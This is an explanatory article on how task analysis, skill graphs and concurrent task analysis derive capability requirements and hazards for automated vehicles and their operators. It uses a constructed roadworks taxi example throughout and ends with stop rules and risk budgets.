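Engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed a design method based on task analysis, called the real-time control system, or 4D/RCS in its version for uncrewed vehicles. *How task analysis can be used to derive and organize the knowledge* (Barbera, Albus and colleagues, 2004) describes it for autonomous vehicles. The method starts with a task tree, a decision tree that branches into layers of simpler and simpler sequences of sub-tasks. It assumes that the current state of the task determines everything else the vehicle needs at that moment: what to sense, which facts about the world to evaluate, which situations to analyse and which plans to use. For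 example, a car that is overtaking needs to know about oncoming traffic a long way ahead, while a car that is parking does not. Engineers use the finished tree to guide their search for this knowledge and to organise it.

Working backwards from a decision can produce a sensor specification. In the constructed example, the taxi travelling at 50 km/h must have read the board by the time it is 46 metres from the first cone, which is its stopping distance. If it needs two seconds of consistent readings first, it covers 28 metres in that time, so the first reading has to come at 74 metres. At that distance, a 60 cm wide board standing beside the first cone fills about 0.46 degrees of the camera's view. If the software needs 20 pixels across the board to read it, the camera must supply about 43 pixels per degree, or roughly 2,600 across a 60-degree view. If the taxi has already slowed to 30 km/h,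 the first reading can come at about 37 metres, and half the resolution is enough. The resolution required therefore depends on the taxi's speed, which is why a capability needs its conditions written next to it.

A stricter way to handle standards comes from Gyagenda and Roth (2023), in *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*. They give each robot task a "requisite capability set", the minimum that the robot needs to complete it, and count a capability as existing only if its performance is acceptable. One of their measures, reliability, compares how much the robot's errors are allowed to vary with how much they do vary:

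reliability = σ²(required) / σ²(actual), or 0 if σ²(actual) is greater than σ²(required)

Suppose the taxi in the constructed example is allowed to stray from its path with a standard deviation of up to 10 cm. If the real figure is 8 cm, its reliability is 0.0100 / 0.0064, or about 1.6. At 11 cm, the reliability drops to zero and the taxi does not have the capability. This sharp cut-off suits a safety requirement. However, variance measures scatter and not constant error, so a taxi that always drove half a metre too far to the left would get an excellent score. Engineers would need a separate limit for constant error.

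### From a tree to a graph

When an analyst lists the capabilities behind every task, the same ones recur. The taxi in the constructed example must locate the lanes to read signs, choose a path and hold its position. In a tree, each item has only one item above it, so "locate the lanes" would have to appear three times. The reusable subroutines that Huddlestone and Stanton recommend would save some writing, but they would not make it obvious that one dirty camera can disrupt all three tasks at once.

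A skill graph includes each capability only once, with an arrow to it from everything that depends on it. The capability of the whole system is at the top, and the sensors and actuators, such as the brakes, are at the bottom. Any capability that the analyst divides must have at least two others below it, and no chain of arrows may lead back to its start. Reschka, Bagschik and colleagues set out these rules in 2015 in *Ability and skill graphs for system modeling, online monitoring, and decision support*. They note that role-playing computer games already used something similar, in which a character's higher talents rely on lower ones.

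Adaptive cruise control, for example, holds a set speed but slows down behind other cars. Controlling the speed and controlling the distance to the car in front both depend on being able to accelerate. Controlling the speed and picking out which car to follow both depend on estimating what the driver wants. Each arrow between two capabilities specifies the quality that the upper one requires from the lower one, which can differ from arrow to arrow. A car near its top speed may be able to accelerate at only 0.1 m/s². This hardly affects its distance to the car in front, but it prevents the car from reaching a higher speed set by the driver.

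A capability shared by several tasks has to meet the strictest requirement among them. If a hypothetical taxi needs lane positions accurate to within a metre for reading signs and to within 20 cm for choosing a path, engineers have to build and test for 20 cm. Gyagenda and Roth treat capabilities as independent even when they share underlying behaviours, which simplifies scoring but hides the connections between them.

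A requirement for the whole vehicle can lead to requirements for individual skills. *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) describes an unmanned vehicle that follows road workers along the hard shoulder of a German motorway at up to 10 km/h, to protect them from traffic. It must never drift into the next lane. For the skill "follow hard shoulder", this means staying at least 0.28 m from the left lane marking. For "control lateral dynamics", which lies below it in the graph, it means overshooting by at most 0.28 m. The two figures are consistent only if the vehicle aims for a line at least 0.56 m from the marking, or 0.66 m if its estimate of the marking's position could be wrong by 0.1 m. Nolte and colleagues therefore want that estimate to come with a measure of its uncertainty.

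The words "skill" and "ability" have swapped meanings in this literature. In a 2015 paper, an ability graph was the abstract design, and it became a skill graph once engineers had built the system and could measure its performance. Two years later Nolte and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier paper, explained that they had misread a German source and reversed the terms. Under the new usage, a skill is an activity that the system must carry out, and an ability is how well it can currently do so. *How to Drive* (Pfab, Gehrke and Diermeyer, 2024) still follows the 2015 usage, while *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (Schubert, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by using "capability graph".

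There is also some disagreement about what an arrow means. Pfab and colleagues insist that it does not represent a flow of information. In their example, reading a book depends on turning letters into words and on making sense of words. Making sense of words does not depend on turning letters into words, they argue, because someone can interpret a set of words even if they are not the words on the page. Applied strictly, this rule would seem to remove an arrow from the cruise control graph, where choosing which car to follow depends on detecting the cars. Analysts can defend either reading, but they have to agree on one, or they will draw different graphs of the same system.

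The graph below converts task 2.1 of the constructed tree, using the stricter reading. Each letter stands for one capability, however often it appears.

```
              A
     +--------+--------+
     |        |        |
     B        C        D
    / \      / \      / \
   F   G    E   F    G   H
           / \          / \
          F   G        F   G
```

| | Capability (constructed example) | Standard |
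|---|---|---|
| A | Read signs, signals and barriers | Every device in view has a meaning and a lane by 46 m before the first cone |
| B | Find every device | Misses nothing the size of a cone or larger within 74 m |
| C | Work out what each device means | Reads "stop" as "go" at most once in 10,000 approaches |
| D | Work out which lane each device applies to | Gives the right lane or reports that it does not know |
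| E | Tell road workers from other people | Includes workers who are partly hidden or facing away |
| F | Take camera images | 43 pixels per degree, by day and night |
| G | Measure distances | To within 20 cm at up to 74 m |
| H | Locate the lanes | To within 20 cm, even where old and temporary markings overlap |

Drawing this as a tree takes 14 boxes for eight capabilities, because F and G each appear four times. If low sun blinds the camera, the taxi loses F and can't interpret the board, recognise the worker or reliably find the lanes, but G still gives it the distance to the cones. It can therefore stop in front of them, though it probably can't turn round safely, since that requires knowing where the lanes are. The graph shows which capabilities are lost, but the analyst still needs the task tree and its plans to determine what the taxi should do, because a skill graph doesn't contain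 any order or conditions.

The next step is to connect the capabilities to parts. Schubert and colleagues did this for a research vehicle with four electric motors, one per wheel, and hydraulic brakes. The motors can both speed up and slow the vehicle, so they contribute to "accelerate" and "decelerate", while the brakes contribute only to "decelerate". Following a set speed requires more capabilities than stopping does, so a fault can prevent the vehicle from following a set speed but leave it able to stop. Their software estimates the quality of each capability while the vehicle is driving, using experts' rules about how strongly one thing affects another. They admit that releasing a vehicle whose supervision rested on expert intuition would be risky, and offer the rules as a starting point for proper measurements.

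### Deriving capabilities from the operating conditions

Experts usually draw skill graphs by hand, and they forget skills and dependencies. When the ODD changes, they also have trouble updating every affected graph. *A Knowledge-based Approach for the Automatic Construction of Skill Graphs* (Jatzkowski, Menzel and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that automates much of this work.

Experts first draw a basic graph for each behaviour, containing only the skills it requires in every environment. To keep in lane, for instance, a vehicle always has to perceive the course of the lane, estimate its own position and motion, plan a path and control its sideways movement. The experts also build a knowledge base of things that can be present on German motorways and city streets, and link each one to the skills needed to deal with it. A user then selects a behaviour and ticks what the operational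 design domain (ODD) contains. If the user ticks solid and dashed lane markings, the program adds "perceive solid lane markings" and "perceive dashed lane markings", and links both to "perceive lane markings". It then adds any other skills that the new ones need, and repeats this until none are missing.

Experts who examined the generated graphs found no missing skills or dependencies. When Jatzkowski and colleagues compared some of these graphs with hand-drawn ones, the errors were in the hand-drawn graphs, which had inconsistencies, missing dependencies and, rarely, missing skills. This is encouraging, although they do not report how many graphs they compared. A gap in the knowledge base would affect every graph that relies on that part, but correcting the gap once would correct all of them.

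For simplicity, Jatzkowski and colleagues left temporary changes to the road, including roadworks, out of the knowledge base. Adding roadworks to the constructed taxi's ODD would therefore add no capabilities to its graphs until someone had entered cones, temporary signs and stop/go boards and linked them to skills. They also left out weather, because they regard it as affecting how well a vehicle must do something rather than what it must be able to do.

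McKnight and Adams's snow-covered hill is a reason to doubt that the two separate so neatly. Their method was otherwise very similar, since they also listed what can be on the road and asked what each item requires. But they also examined combinations of items, whereas the program links skills to individual items. In the constructed roadworks example, the old white lines and the temporary yellow ones each require the taxi to perceive lane markings, but it has to decide which set is valid only when both are present. Absent features can be just as easy to miss. Jatzkowski and colleagues point out that a road without lane markings may require extra skills, so the user has to enter the lack of markings as if it were an object.

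Alternatives need some care as well. A vehicle can find the course of its lane from a map or from camera images, and in both cases it must know its own position. In logical form:

perceive the lane's course = estimate position AND (use the map OR use camera images)

If all three arrows meant "depends on", a reader would conclude from the graph that losing the map disables the vehicle. Jatzkowski and colleagues use dashed arrows for "may depend on", and include every alternative so that designers can remove the ones they don't want. When a graph has many dashed arrows, though, a reader still can't tell which capabilities can replace each other. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) describes the opposite difficulty. In its graphs an arrow means that one capability is enough to provide another, so they can show alternatives but not that two capabilities are needed together. An analyst needs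 an additional mark for the other case, whichever meaning the arrows have.

### One graph for any driver

Pfab and colleagues wanted a graph that would apply equally to a person at the wheel, a remote operator and a computer. They took six existing descriptions of driving, ranging from a psychological model of how people process information to an overview of software for automated vehicles. They hoped that anything one description missed would appear in another. They turned each description into a graph, then reworded every item so that it no longer implied a particular kind of driver. For example, "listen to the navigation system" became "obtain navigation information". Finally, they merged the items that meant the same thing and simplified the result.

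The graph was tested against a turning manoeuvre from the German driving test, an open-source software package for automated driving called Autoware, and a case in which a remote operator has to help a car past a badly parked vehicle. It roughly covered all three. The driving test requires candidates to stay on the right-hand side of the road, which appears in the graph only as part of obeying traffic rules. Traffic lights appear only as an example within a broader item, although traffic signs have their own. The graph also includes perceiving sounds, weather and the state of the road surface, none of which appear in the overview of Autoware's modules.

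Pfab and colleagues take this as support for the graph's completeness, but the support is fairly weak because an item as broad as "perception" will cover almost any test case. The graph is probably more useful for noticing that a piece of software has no module for sounds than for proving that nothing is missing.

Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, use a shared set of capabilities for automated and remote driving. In their main example, an automated car reaches roadworks that it can't handle and calls a remote operator, who drives it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the car, and the car is somewhere its own software was not designed for. On a list of separate tasks, "drive automatically" and "drive remotely" would both look complete, but the list would lack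 a capability that both depend on, which is bringing the car to a stop with as little risk as possible without outside help. Brettin and colleagues propose that this capability should limit where the car may operate in either mode.

Brettin and colleagues also address an objection that has become more pressing as developers replace separate modules with a single neural network that turns sensor data into a driving path: such a network has no component for finding the cones. They answer that the network must still contain the capability implicitly. They don't argue for this claim, but it fits the definition of a capability as something the system can do, whatever component does it. However, engineers can't test the capability on its own and have to infer it from what the whole vehicle does when they move the cones.

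Some developers are adding separate skills to such networks instead. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) defines a skill as software that handles a particular kind of problem, such as passing an obstruction and returning to the lane. Each skill has a contract that specifies when it applies, which channels it requires, how it produces its output, when it has finished and when it is ready to hand over. This work is separate from skill graphs, but the contract closely resembles an operation in HTA, which has an input, an action and feedback. The contract also restores the starting and stopping conditions that a skill graph leaves out.

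### Short lists from industry

Car makers have mostly used a quicker method. In 2019 eleven companies, including BMW, Volkswagen, Intel and Baidu, published *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), which lists only 13 capabilities. It derives them from general principles of safety and cybersecurity, not from an analysis of what drivers do. Seven concern normal operation, and the other six concern faults and changes of control, such as noticing that the back-up mode is unavailable and making sure the person responsible for the vehicle knows which mode it is in. The publication influenced later standards work. ISO/TR 4804, a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization, defines a minimal risk manoeuvre in nearly the same words.

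A list this short is easy to check against a task tree. The table compares the seven capabilities for normal operation with the constructed roadworks tree.

| Capability in *Safety First for Automated Driving* | Where it appears in the constructed tree |
|---|---|
| Determine location | Implied by 2.2, which compares the road with a map |
| Perceive relevant objects nearby | 1 and 2.1 |
| Predict what relevant objects will do | Nowhere |
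| Create a collision-free and lawful driving plan | 3 and 5 |
| Carry out the driving plan | 4 |
| Communicate and interact with other road users | Nowhere |
| Notice when performance is below specification | Only in part, through the result "unclear" |

The comparison shows that the constructed taxi lacks two important tasks: predicting whether the worker will step into the open lane, and indicating before it pulls out or turns back. A human driver does both without thinking, which is probably why the analyst overlooked them. The analyst should add both to the tree before going further.

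However, the short list could not replace the tree. Wood and colleagues state that their capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, and that others will be needed depending on the product. "Perceive relevant objects" covers cones, boards and workers without naming them, so a test team could not tell from that phrase whether a vehicle had passed. They write that what counts as relevant depends on how the developer defines the system. A developer who starts from the list still has to work out from the tasks or operating conditions that a stop/go board is relevant.

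## How tasks shared between people and machines are analysed together

The constructed roadworks tree describes a taxi that works alone, but a fleet of driverless taxis usually needs people too. Remote operators advise taxis that get stuck, and a maintenance crew decides which taxis are fit to go out. One tree can cover a whole team, as in Annett's warship example. But a tree groups tasks by the goal they serve, so it does not readily show when one team member is waiting for information from another.

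Suppose the firm in the constructed example adds a remote operator, who helps whenever task 2 gives "unclear". The stopped taxi sends its camera images, the operator replies with a path through the works, and the taxi drives along it. Under plan 0, the taxi still turns back after three minutes. New roadworks then stop five taxis at once, and the operator needs 50 seconds for each. The first three get their paths after 50, 100 and 150 seconds. The fourth gets its path after 200 seconds, when it has already been turning round for 20 seconds and is standing across the road, and the path instructs it to drive forward. The taxi and the operator have both followed their plans correctly, so an analyst who checked each plan separately would have found nothing wrong.

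### From a sequence of events to a tree for each agent

Concurrent Task Analysis (CoTA) is a form of HTA that gives every agent its own tree and marks where the trees depend on one another. An agent is any person, crew or machine that makes decisions during the operation. CoTA is one of two parts of the Human-System Interaction in Autonomy (H-SIA) framework, which *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* (2019) presents for collisions involving autonomous ships. The division of work on such a ship can change during a voyage, because people on shore might supervise it for one part and steer it by remote control for another.

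The other half of the framework is the event sequence diagram, which the analyst draws first. It starts from something that disturbs the operation and follows a series of yes-or-no events to several possible endings. Ramos, Thieme and colleagues (2019), in *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, describe a flowchart of questions about the system's design that guides the drawing, so that others can trace and repeat the work. A diagram for the constructed taxi might look like this:

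```
The taxi cannot tell whether the road is open
      |
Taxi stops before the first cone? --------- no --> risk of collision
      | yes
Taxi asks the operator for help? ---------- no --> taxi turns back
      | yes
Operator replies within three minutes? ---- no --> taxi turns back
      | yes
Operator's path stays in the open lane? --- no --> risk of entering
      | yes                                        closed space
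Taxi drives along the path? --------------- no --> taxi is stranded
      | yes
Taxi passes the roadworks
```

The analyst next chooses the agents and writes task 0, the overall goal. The analyst then turns each event into a top-level task for the main agent in that event, and records in a table which event became which task. In the ship example, the event in which the ship detects a vessel it might hit becomes the task "detect the collision candidate". The analyst divides this task into steps such as gathering data, processing it and applying the relevant rules.

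Some necessary tasks, such as watching the road and keeping the radio link open, go on all the time and have no event of their own, so the analyst has to add these "parallel tasks" separately. The maintenance crew is also missing from the diagram above because it did its work hours earlier, so the workshop needs its own diagram.

The analyst divides each task until it belongs to only one of three phases: collecting information, making a decision or taking an action. This scheme, the IDA model, comes from research on how nuclear power plant operators respond to accidents. Ramos and Thieme's team extended it to machines, so that human and machine tasks are divided into the same kind of unit. *New Design Solutions and Procedures for Ensuring Meaningful Human Control* (Thieme, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) adds that the division must also go far enough to show two kinds of dependence. An interface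 task needs input from another agent or sends output to one. The outcome of a trigger task determines whether a later task happens.

On a CoTA diagram, a circle with an arrow leaving it marks an output to another agent, and a circle with an arrow entering it marks an input. The table below shows part of the three constructed trees, with the links in brackets.

| Agent (constructed example) | Information | Decision | Action |
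|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | T1 Take camera images; T4 Receive the path (from O4) | T2 Judge the road "unclear"; T5 Check that the path misses the cones | T3 Ask for help and send the images (to O2); T6 Drive along the path |
| Remote operator | O1 Receive the clearance (from M4); O2 Receive the images (from T3) | O3 Pick the open lane | O4 Draw a path on the image and send it (to T4) |
| Maintenance crew | M1 Read the taxi's fault log | M2 Decide whether the camera needs realigning | M3 Realign the camera; M4 Clear the taxi for service (to O1) |

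Each link requires two capabilities, because one agent must be able to send the message and another must be able to use it. An ordinary HTA of the taxi alone would identify only the taxi's capability.

Thieme and colleagues used the links to write an emergency procedure for an uncrewed ferry, designed to carry 25 passengers in the Norwegian city of Florø. The ferry would have no life rafts. After a fire or a leak, it would hold its position or drop anchor, and a safety supervisor would come out by boat while staff at a remote centre talked to the passengers. Thieme and colleagues used trees for the ferry, the supervisor and the centre to derive a six-step procedure, which shows the three agents side by side and lists the information each needs at every step. For example, all three need the type, severity and location of any damage, so the ferry needs a fire detection system that reports where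 a fire is and how bad it is, rather than a simple alarm.

### How a failure passes from one agent to another

CoTA is "success-oriented", meaning its trees contain what each agent must do for the work to succeed. To study failure, the analyst supposes that one task fails and follows the arrows to the tasks that depend on it.

Suppose the constructed taxi's maintenance crew fits a new camera and leaves it pointing one degree to the side. The crew clears the taxi for service, and that afternoon the taxi requests an operator's help at some roadworks. The operator picks the correct lane and draws a path down the middle of it. The taxi calculates where that path lies on the ground from the camera's assumed angle. At 32 metres ahead, a one-degree error moves the path sideways by about 55 cm. A taxi 1.9 metres wide has only that much room on each side in a three-metre lane, so it would leave the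 lane if it followed the path any further without correcting it.

Task T5, checking that the path misses the cones, will catch this error if the taxi checks the path against its lidar. If the taxi uses the camera instead, the path will pass the check, because the error moves the cones and the path by the same amount.

An analyst could easily leave this failure out of the trees. The Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences' *Concurrent Task Analysis for Autonomous Systems Safety* describes the links between agents as commands, requests or transfers of data. A crooked camera is none of these, and every message in the example arrived as it should. An analyst who drew arrows only for messages would not connect M3, where the error happened, to T1, where it first had an effect.

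Many accidents need several failures at once, which a chain of arrows from one failure to the next doesn't show. Fault trees can show these combinations, because they start with an unwanted event and work backwards through the failures that could cause it, alone or together. *A generic approach to analysing failures in human–system interaction in autonomy* (2020) added fault trees to the ship framework because CoTA had covered only what the agents must do to succeed.

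*Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems* (Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues, 2024) includes a fault tree for a remote operator who does not realise that a vehicle needs help. The operator may have failed to monitor the vehicle properly, or the vehicle may have failed to send the information the operator needed to judge its condition. The second failure can happen because a maintenance crew did not follow the procedure for updating the vehicle's software. In that case, an accident investigator who looked only at the last person involved would blame the operator, although more operator training would not have helped.

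### A driverless taxi fleet and its workshop

Research on automated driving has concentrated on the vehicle. Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Operational safety hazard identification methodology for automated driving systems fleets*, argue that no one had formally developed a comprehensive method for identifying the hazards of running a driverless taxi service and assigning responsibility for them. The fleets they consider consist of Level 4 vehicles, which do all the driving within their operational design domain (ODD) and are supposed to stop safely on their own if something goes wrong.

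*Safety hazard identification of inspection and maintenance operations for Automated Driving Systems* (Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues, 2023) applies CoTA to the workshop of an automated vehicle fleet. The model has three agents. The vehicle has six top-level tasks on the road, including driving, deciding whether it needs to stop, and checking itself for faults. The remote operators have three tasks during maintenance, such as sending a vehicle's records to the workshop. The workshop has six tasks, shared among coordinators, inspectors and a repair crew.

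Each hazard is the failure of an event in the sequence diagram. The workshop has eight: it may fail to report a missing vehicle, inspect a vehicle, inspect it correctly, follow the clearance procedure, make repairs, do preventive maintenance, arrange outside maintenance, or install updates correctly. These can lead to the workshop clearing a vehicle that is not fit for the road. The study treats that outcome as worse than a vehicle stuck in the workshop, because the fault may stay hidden until the vehicle is carrying passengers. It then assigns ten responsibilities:

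| Crew | Responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Coordinators | Keep to the maintenance schedule; receive vehicles and report missing ones; collect each vehicle's records; instruct the other crews in procedures and changes to them |
| Inspectors | Follow the inspection procedure; interpret the diagnostic records and report odd behaviour; clear the vehicle or pass it to the repair crew |
| Repair crew | Do simple repairs and preventive work; install updates and calibrate instruments; ask the developer for help with harder jobs |

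The study calls instructing the crews an overarching responsibility, yet none of the eight hazards is a failure to instruct them, presumably because giving instructions is not an event in the diagram. An inspector could follow an out-of-date checklist perfectly and still clear an unfit vehicle. It would therefore be sensible to ask both which responsibility covers each hazard and what happens if someone neglects each responsibility.

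### Trucks with a safety driver

Sharing becomes harder when a person and a computer can both do the same task. Cosmin-Spanoche, Correa-Jullian and colleagues (2024), in *Deriving human-system safety metrics for heavy-duty automated vehicle applications*, studied automated vehicles of more than about 11.8 tonnes, mostly trucks, with a safety driver. The driver takes the truck to the highway, hands control to the software, and takes it back at the edge of the operational design domain (ODD) or in an emergency. The driver has six top-level tasks and the software has seven, but several, including planning and carrying out the driving, appear in both task trees. The analysis therefore has to establish who is doing them at any moment.

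The links between the trees show that a takeover depends on both the driver and the software. The driver decides to take over and makes an input, such as turning the wheel. The software then has to detect the input and recognise that the driver is in control. If it does not, the takeover fails even though the driver did everything right, and the driver and the software could both end up steering.

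Cosmin-Spanoche and colleagues set out to identify the safety driver's most critical tasks, but they do not rank the tasks or set a threshold for "critical". They follow the paths to failure in the event diagrams and look for something they could measure about each task on those paths. They list four measures for alerts and ten for changes of control, such as the percentage of the driver's takeover attempts that succeed. It is difficult to record whether a driver has noticed an alert, so they suggest counting the alerts that the driver does not act on. This count would also include alerts that the driver noticed and was right to ignore.

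One of the event diagrams shows a truck approaching the edge of its operational design domain (ODD). The software should detect the limit and prompt the driver to take over, though the driver may also notice it unprompted. If the driver does not respond, the truck should stop by itself. If the truck crosses the limit anyway, the software, the driver and a remote control room each have another chance to detect it.

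Much of that protection relies on the software. If the software has not detected the limit, it cannot warn anyone and probably will not stop for it. Control room staff can then help only if they find out in some other way, for example by seeing the truck's position on a map.

### Effort and assumptions

The study of a hypothetical, generic fleet by Ma and colleagues gives an idea of how much work it takes to analyse a whole fleet. They drew four event sequence diagrams, with more than 100 events and 41 outcomes, and 16 CoTA models, with more than 200 tasks. They then expanded 13 events into fault trees with over 120 further events, and separately analysed 38 control actions and 35 kinds of feedback. This produced 20 hazard scenarios and more than 60 measures to reduce the risks.

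The 200 tasks in 16 models average only about 13 per model, which is far less detailed than the published task trees of driving. Ma and colleagues chose to define hazards for subsystems, not components. A model with so little detail would probably include reading a road worker's board in a larger task such as "perform the driving", without listing it separately. The analyst in the constructed taxi example would therefore still need the detailed roadworks tree, and could use CoTA to connect it to the operator's and crew's task trees.

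To limit the work, Thieme and colleagues covered only the ferry tasks they considered most important for risk. They accept that a full analysis might reveal more information that the agents need. The result also depends on the analyst. Ramos and colleagues concede that, despite the rules, two analysts may identify different parallel tasks and divide the same task differently. They see some benefit in this, since an analyst can adjust the level of detail to the purpose.

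The event diagrams also simplify real events. In the diagram that Ma and colleagues present, only one thing interrupts each trip, although they recognise that several can happen together. A similar diagram for the constructed taxi would not include a trip with both confusing roadworks and a crooked camera. The diagrams also show the order of events but not how long they take. An analyst could draw every link between the operator and the taxis outside the stadium and still miss the clash, unless someone had written down the 50 seconds and the three minutes.

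The trees also do not show how well an agent is performing. An operator has the same tasks whether looking after three taxis or thirty. In *Human-Autonomy Teams*, Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025) propose describing operators and vehicles by the factors that affect their performance, many of which come from studies of control rooms. For example, an operator's attention corresponds to how a vehicle's computer allocates its resources. The proposal is still conceptual, but one of its factors, the number of vehicles per operator, is directly relevant to the stadium example. At 50 seconds per request, one operator can answer three taxis within the three-minute limit, so the firm needs a second operator on duty if it expects five to call at once.

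## When to stop dividing a task

An analyst can divide almost any task again. Reading a road worker's board means finding the board, recognising its shape and reading the word on it, and each of these has smaller steps, down to measuring the brightness of single pixels. Each extra level takes more work than the one before. If each task had four sub-tasks, the tree would have 1,024 lowest-level tasks after five levels and 4,096 after six. At ten minutes per task, examining them all would take about 170 hours for five levels and 680 for six. Analysts therefore use a stop rule, a criterion for when to stop dividing a task.

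### The p × c rule

Annett and Duncan's rule is to stop when the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of failure is acceptable:

stop if p × c ≤ limit

Here p is the probability that the task fails on one occasion, and c is the cost of that failure on a scale the analyst chooses. The rule follows from the search for big sources of error that Chapanis inspired. According to Annett, the analysis should end when no significant source of error is left.

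Suppose that in the constructed roadworks example c is 1 when the taxi enters closed space, and the limit is 0.0006. Task 6, resuming normal driving, might fail once in 100 trips. The taxi would then continue at 30 km/h and annoy the drivers behind it, so the analyst sets c at 0.01. The probability of failure multiplied by c is 0.0001, which is below the limit, so the analyst can stop dividing the task even though it fails fairly often.

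Analysts rarely have good data for p and c. Annett accepts estimates, because the decision to keep dividing a task depends only on their product. Industrial sites often use even rougher methods. Human Reliability Associates' *Enhancing the Performance of Safety Critical Task Analysis* (2026), which draws on the consultancy's work at British sites with major accident hazards, recommends using a risk matrix of likelihood and severity to find which parts of a complex HTA to divide further.

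One objection to the rule is that multiplying p by c can give a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster the same score. A failure with p = 0.01 and c = 0.05 gives 0.0005, and so does one with p = 0.000001 and c = 500. Both pass, but few people would find them equally acceptable. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems, *AC 25.1309-1B*, tells designers to assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however improbable that is, and to make sure that the result is not catastrophic. The taxi's analyst could add a similar second condition, and keep dividing any task whose failure might kill someone until it is clear whether a single fault could cause a death.

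### Other stop rules

Large organisations such as the military often use a fixed number of levels, for example job, task and sub-task. This makes the work easy to plan, and everyone's trees look alike. Annett objects that some parts of the task end up with too much detail and others with too little. In the constructed taxi example, an analyst limited to three levels would have to divide resuming normal driving as finely as reading the signs.

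Human Computer Interaction's teaching slides, *task analysis*, suggest expanding only the relevant tasks and stopping at the lowest sensible level of physical movement. The second test works for housework, because nobody needs to explain to a person how to grip a dust bag. It works poorly for a driverless car, because the car has only a few movements to make and most of its difficult work is perceiving and deciding.

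When the analysis is part of a design, Annett suggests stopping before the description specifies any equipment. In the constructed taxi example, the taxi has to detect whether the board shows "stop", which it could do using a camera or a signal from a radio transmitter in the board. Stopping here leaves the engineers free to choose. Once they have chosen, a safety analysis has to go further, because it must cover failures specific to the equipment, such as low sun blinding a camera or a transmitter's battery running out.

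Annett's "ultimate" stop rule is to stop when the analysis has supplied all the information its purpose requires. For example, a 1982 study of air traffic control aimed to decide what to consider automating, so the analysis stopped at tasks that controllers could easily recognise and judge as especially demanding or satisfying. The rule is hard to dispute, but an analyst can't apply it without first working out what information the purpose requires.

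### What a safety analysis needs from a lowest-level task

For a safety analysis, each lowest-level task needs one owner and one testable requirement. The analyst must also be able to identify the ways the task could go wrong and examine them one at a time.

Task 2.1 of the constructed tree, reading signs, signals and barriers, does not qualify as a stopping point. A taxi reported to have "failed to read the signs" may have missed the board, misread it, or applied it to the wrong lane. These failures have different causes and remedies, so an engineer who knows only that task 2.1 failed does not know what to repair. The description is also too general to meet the FAA's definition of a failure mode, which is a specific way in which a system or part may fail.

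The owner is the person or team who can change how the task is done and who answers for it. Each task should have only one owner, for the same reason that tasks 4 and 5 should not both contain braking. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a criterion from an international standard that each requirement should be "unitary", meaning that it covers a single need or capability. A vehicle can meet half of the requirement "finds and correctly reads every sign", and then people will argue about whether it passed.

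Dividing 2.1 once more gives three tasks that meet these conditions. They match three of the capabilities in the skill graph.

| Task (constructed example) | Typical failure | Owner | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1.1 Find every device | Misses a board behind a parked van | Object detection team | Misses nothing the size of a cone or larger within 74 m |
| 2.1.2 Work out what each device means | Reads "stop" as "go" | Sign recognition team | Makes this error at most once in 10,000 approaches |
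| 2.1.3 Work out which lane each device applies to | Applies the board to the oncoming lane | Lane mapping team | Gives the right lane or reports that it does not know |

Each task can still fail in more than one way. For instance, task 2.1.2 can produce the right answer too late. Analysts use guidewords to search for such variations without dividing the task again.

### How division can hide a risk

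The p × c rule has a flaw that is easy to miss when an analyst works through a tree one box at a time. Suppose that task 2 of the constructed tree, establishing whether the road ahead is open, fails once in 1,000 approaches. All the figures here are invented. With c = 1,

p × c = 0.001 × 1 = 0.001

This is above the limit of 0.0006, so the analyst has to divide the task. Half the failures come from 2.1, when the taxi misreads a sign at roadworks that no closure notice mentions. The other half come from 2.2, when it overlooks a notice about a road where workers have not yet put up signs. Either failure alone gives a wrong answer, and c is still 1.

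| Task | p | c | p × c | Within 0.0006? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 before division | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | No |
| 2.1 | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| 2.2 | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.0005 | Yes |

Both sub-tasks pass, so the analyst stops dividing. But the taxi is as dangerous as before, because the two risks still add up to 0.001. An analyst can get any task through the rule by cutting it into enough pieces.

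The analyst can fix this by setting the limit for the parent task and dividing it among the sub-tasks. If task 2 has a limit of 0.0006, then 2.1 and 2.2 get 0.0003 each, and both now fail. Dividing the 0.0003 for 2.1 equally among its three sub-tasks gives each of them 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 approaches, which is the standard for reading the board in the table above.

With a budget, dividing a task can no longer make its risk look smaller, so the analyst has to find something to fix. Suppose that 2.1.2 causes 0.00045 of the 0.0005, mostly because the software outputs a guess when the worker holds the board at an angle. The engineers change it to report "unclear" instead, which makes the taxi stop. This removes nine-tenths of the failures from 2.1.2 but causes some unnecessary stops. The risk from 2.1 falls to 0.000095. Task 2.2 still exceeds its share at 0.0005, but the total is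 0.000595, just inside the limit, so the analyst can move the unused part of 2.1's budget to 2.2.

Aircraft designers have long divided a single limit on accident risk among an aircraft's possible failures. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the objective for all the systems of an aircraft together was less than one accident per 10 million flying hours. If a large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each may occur at most once per billion hours. These individual limits are too loose if the true number of conditions is higher than 100. An aircraft with 300 such conditions could meet every individual limit and have three times the accidents that the objective allows.

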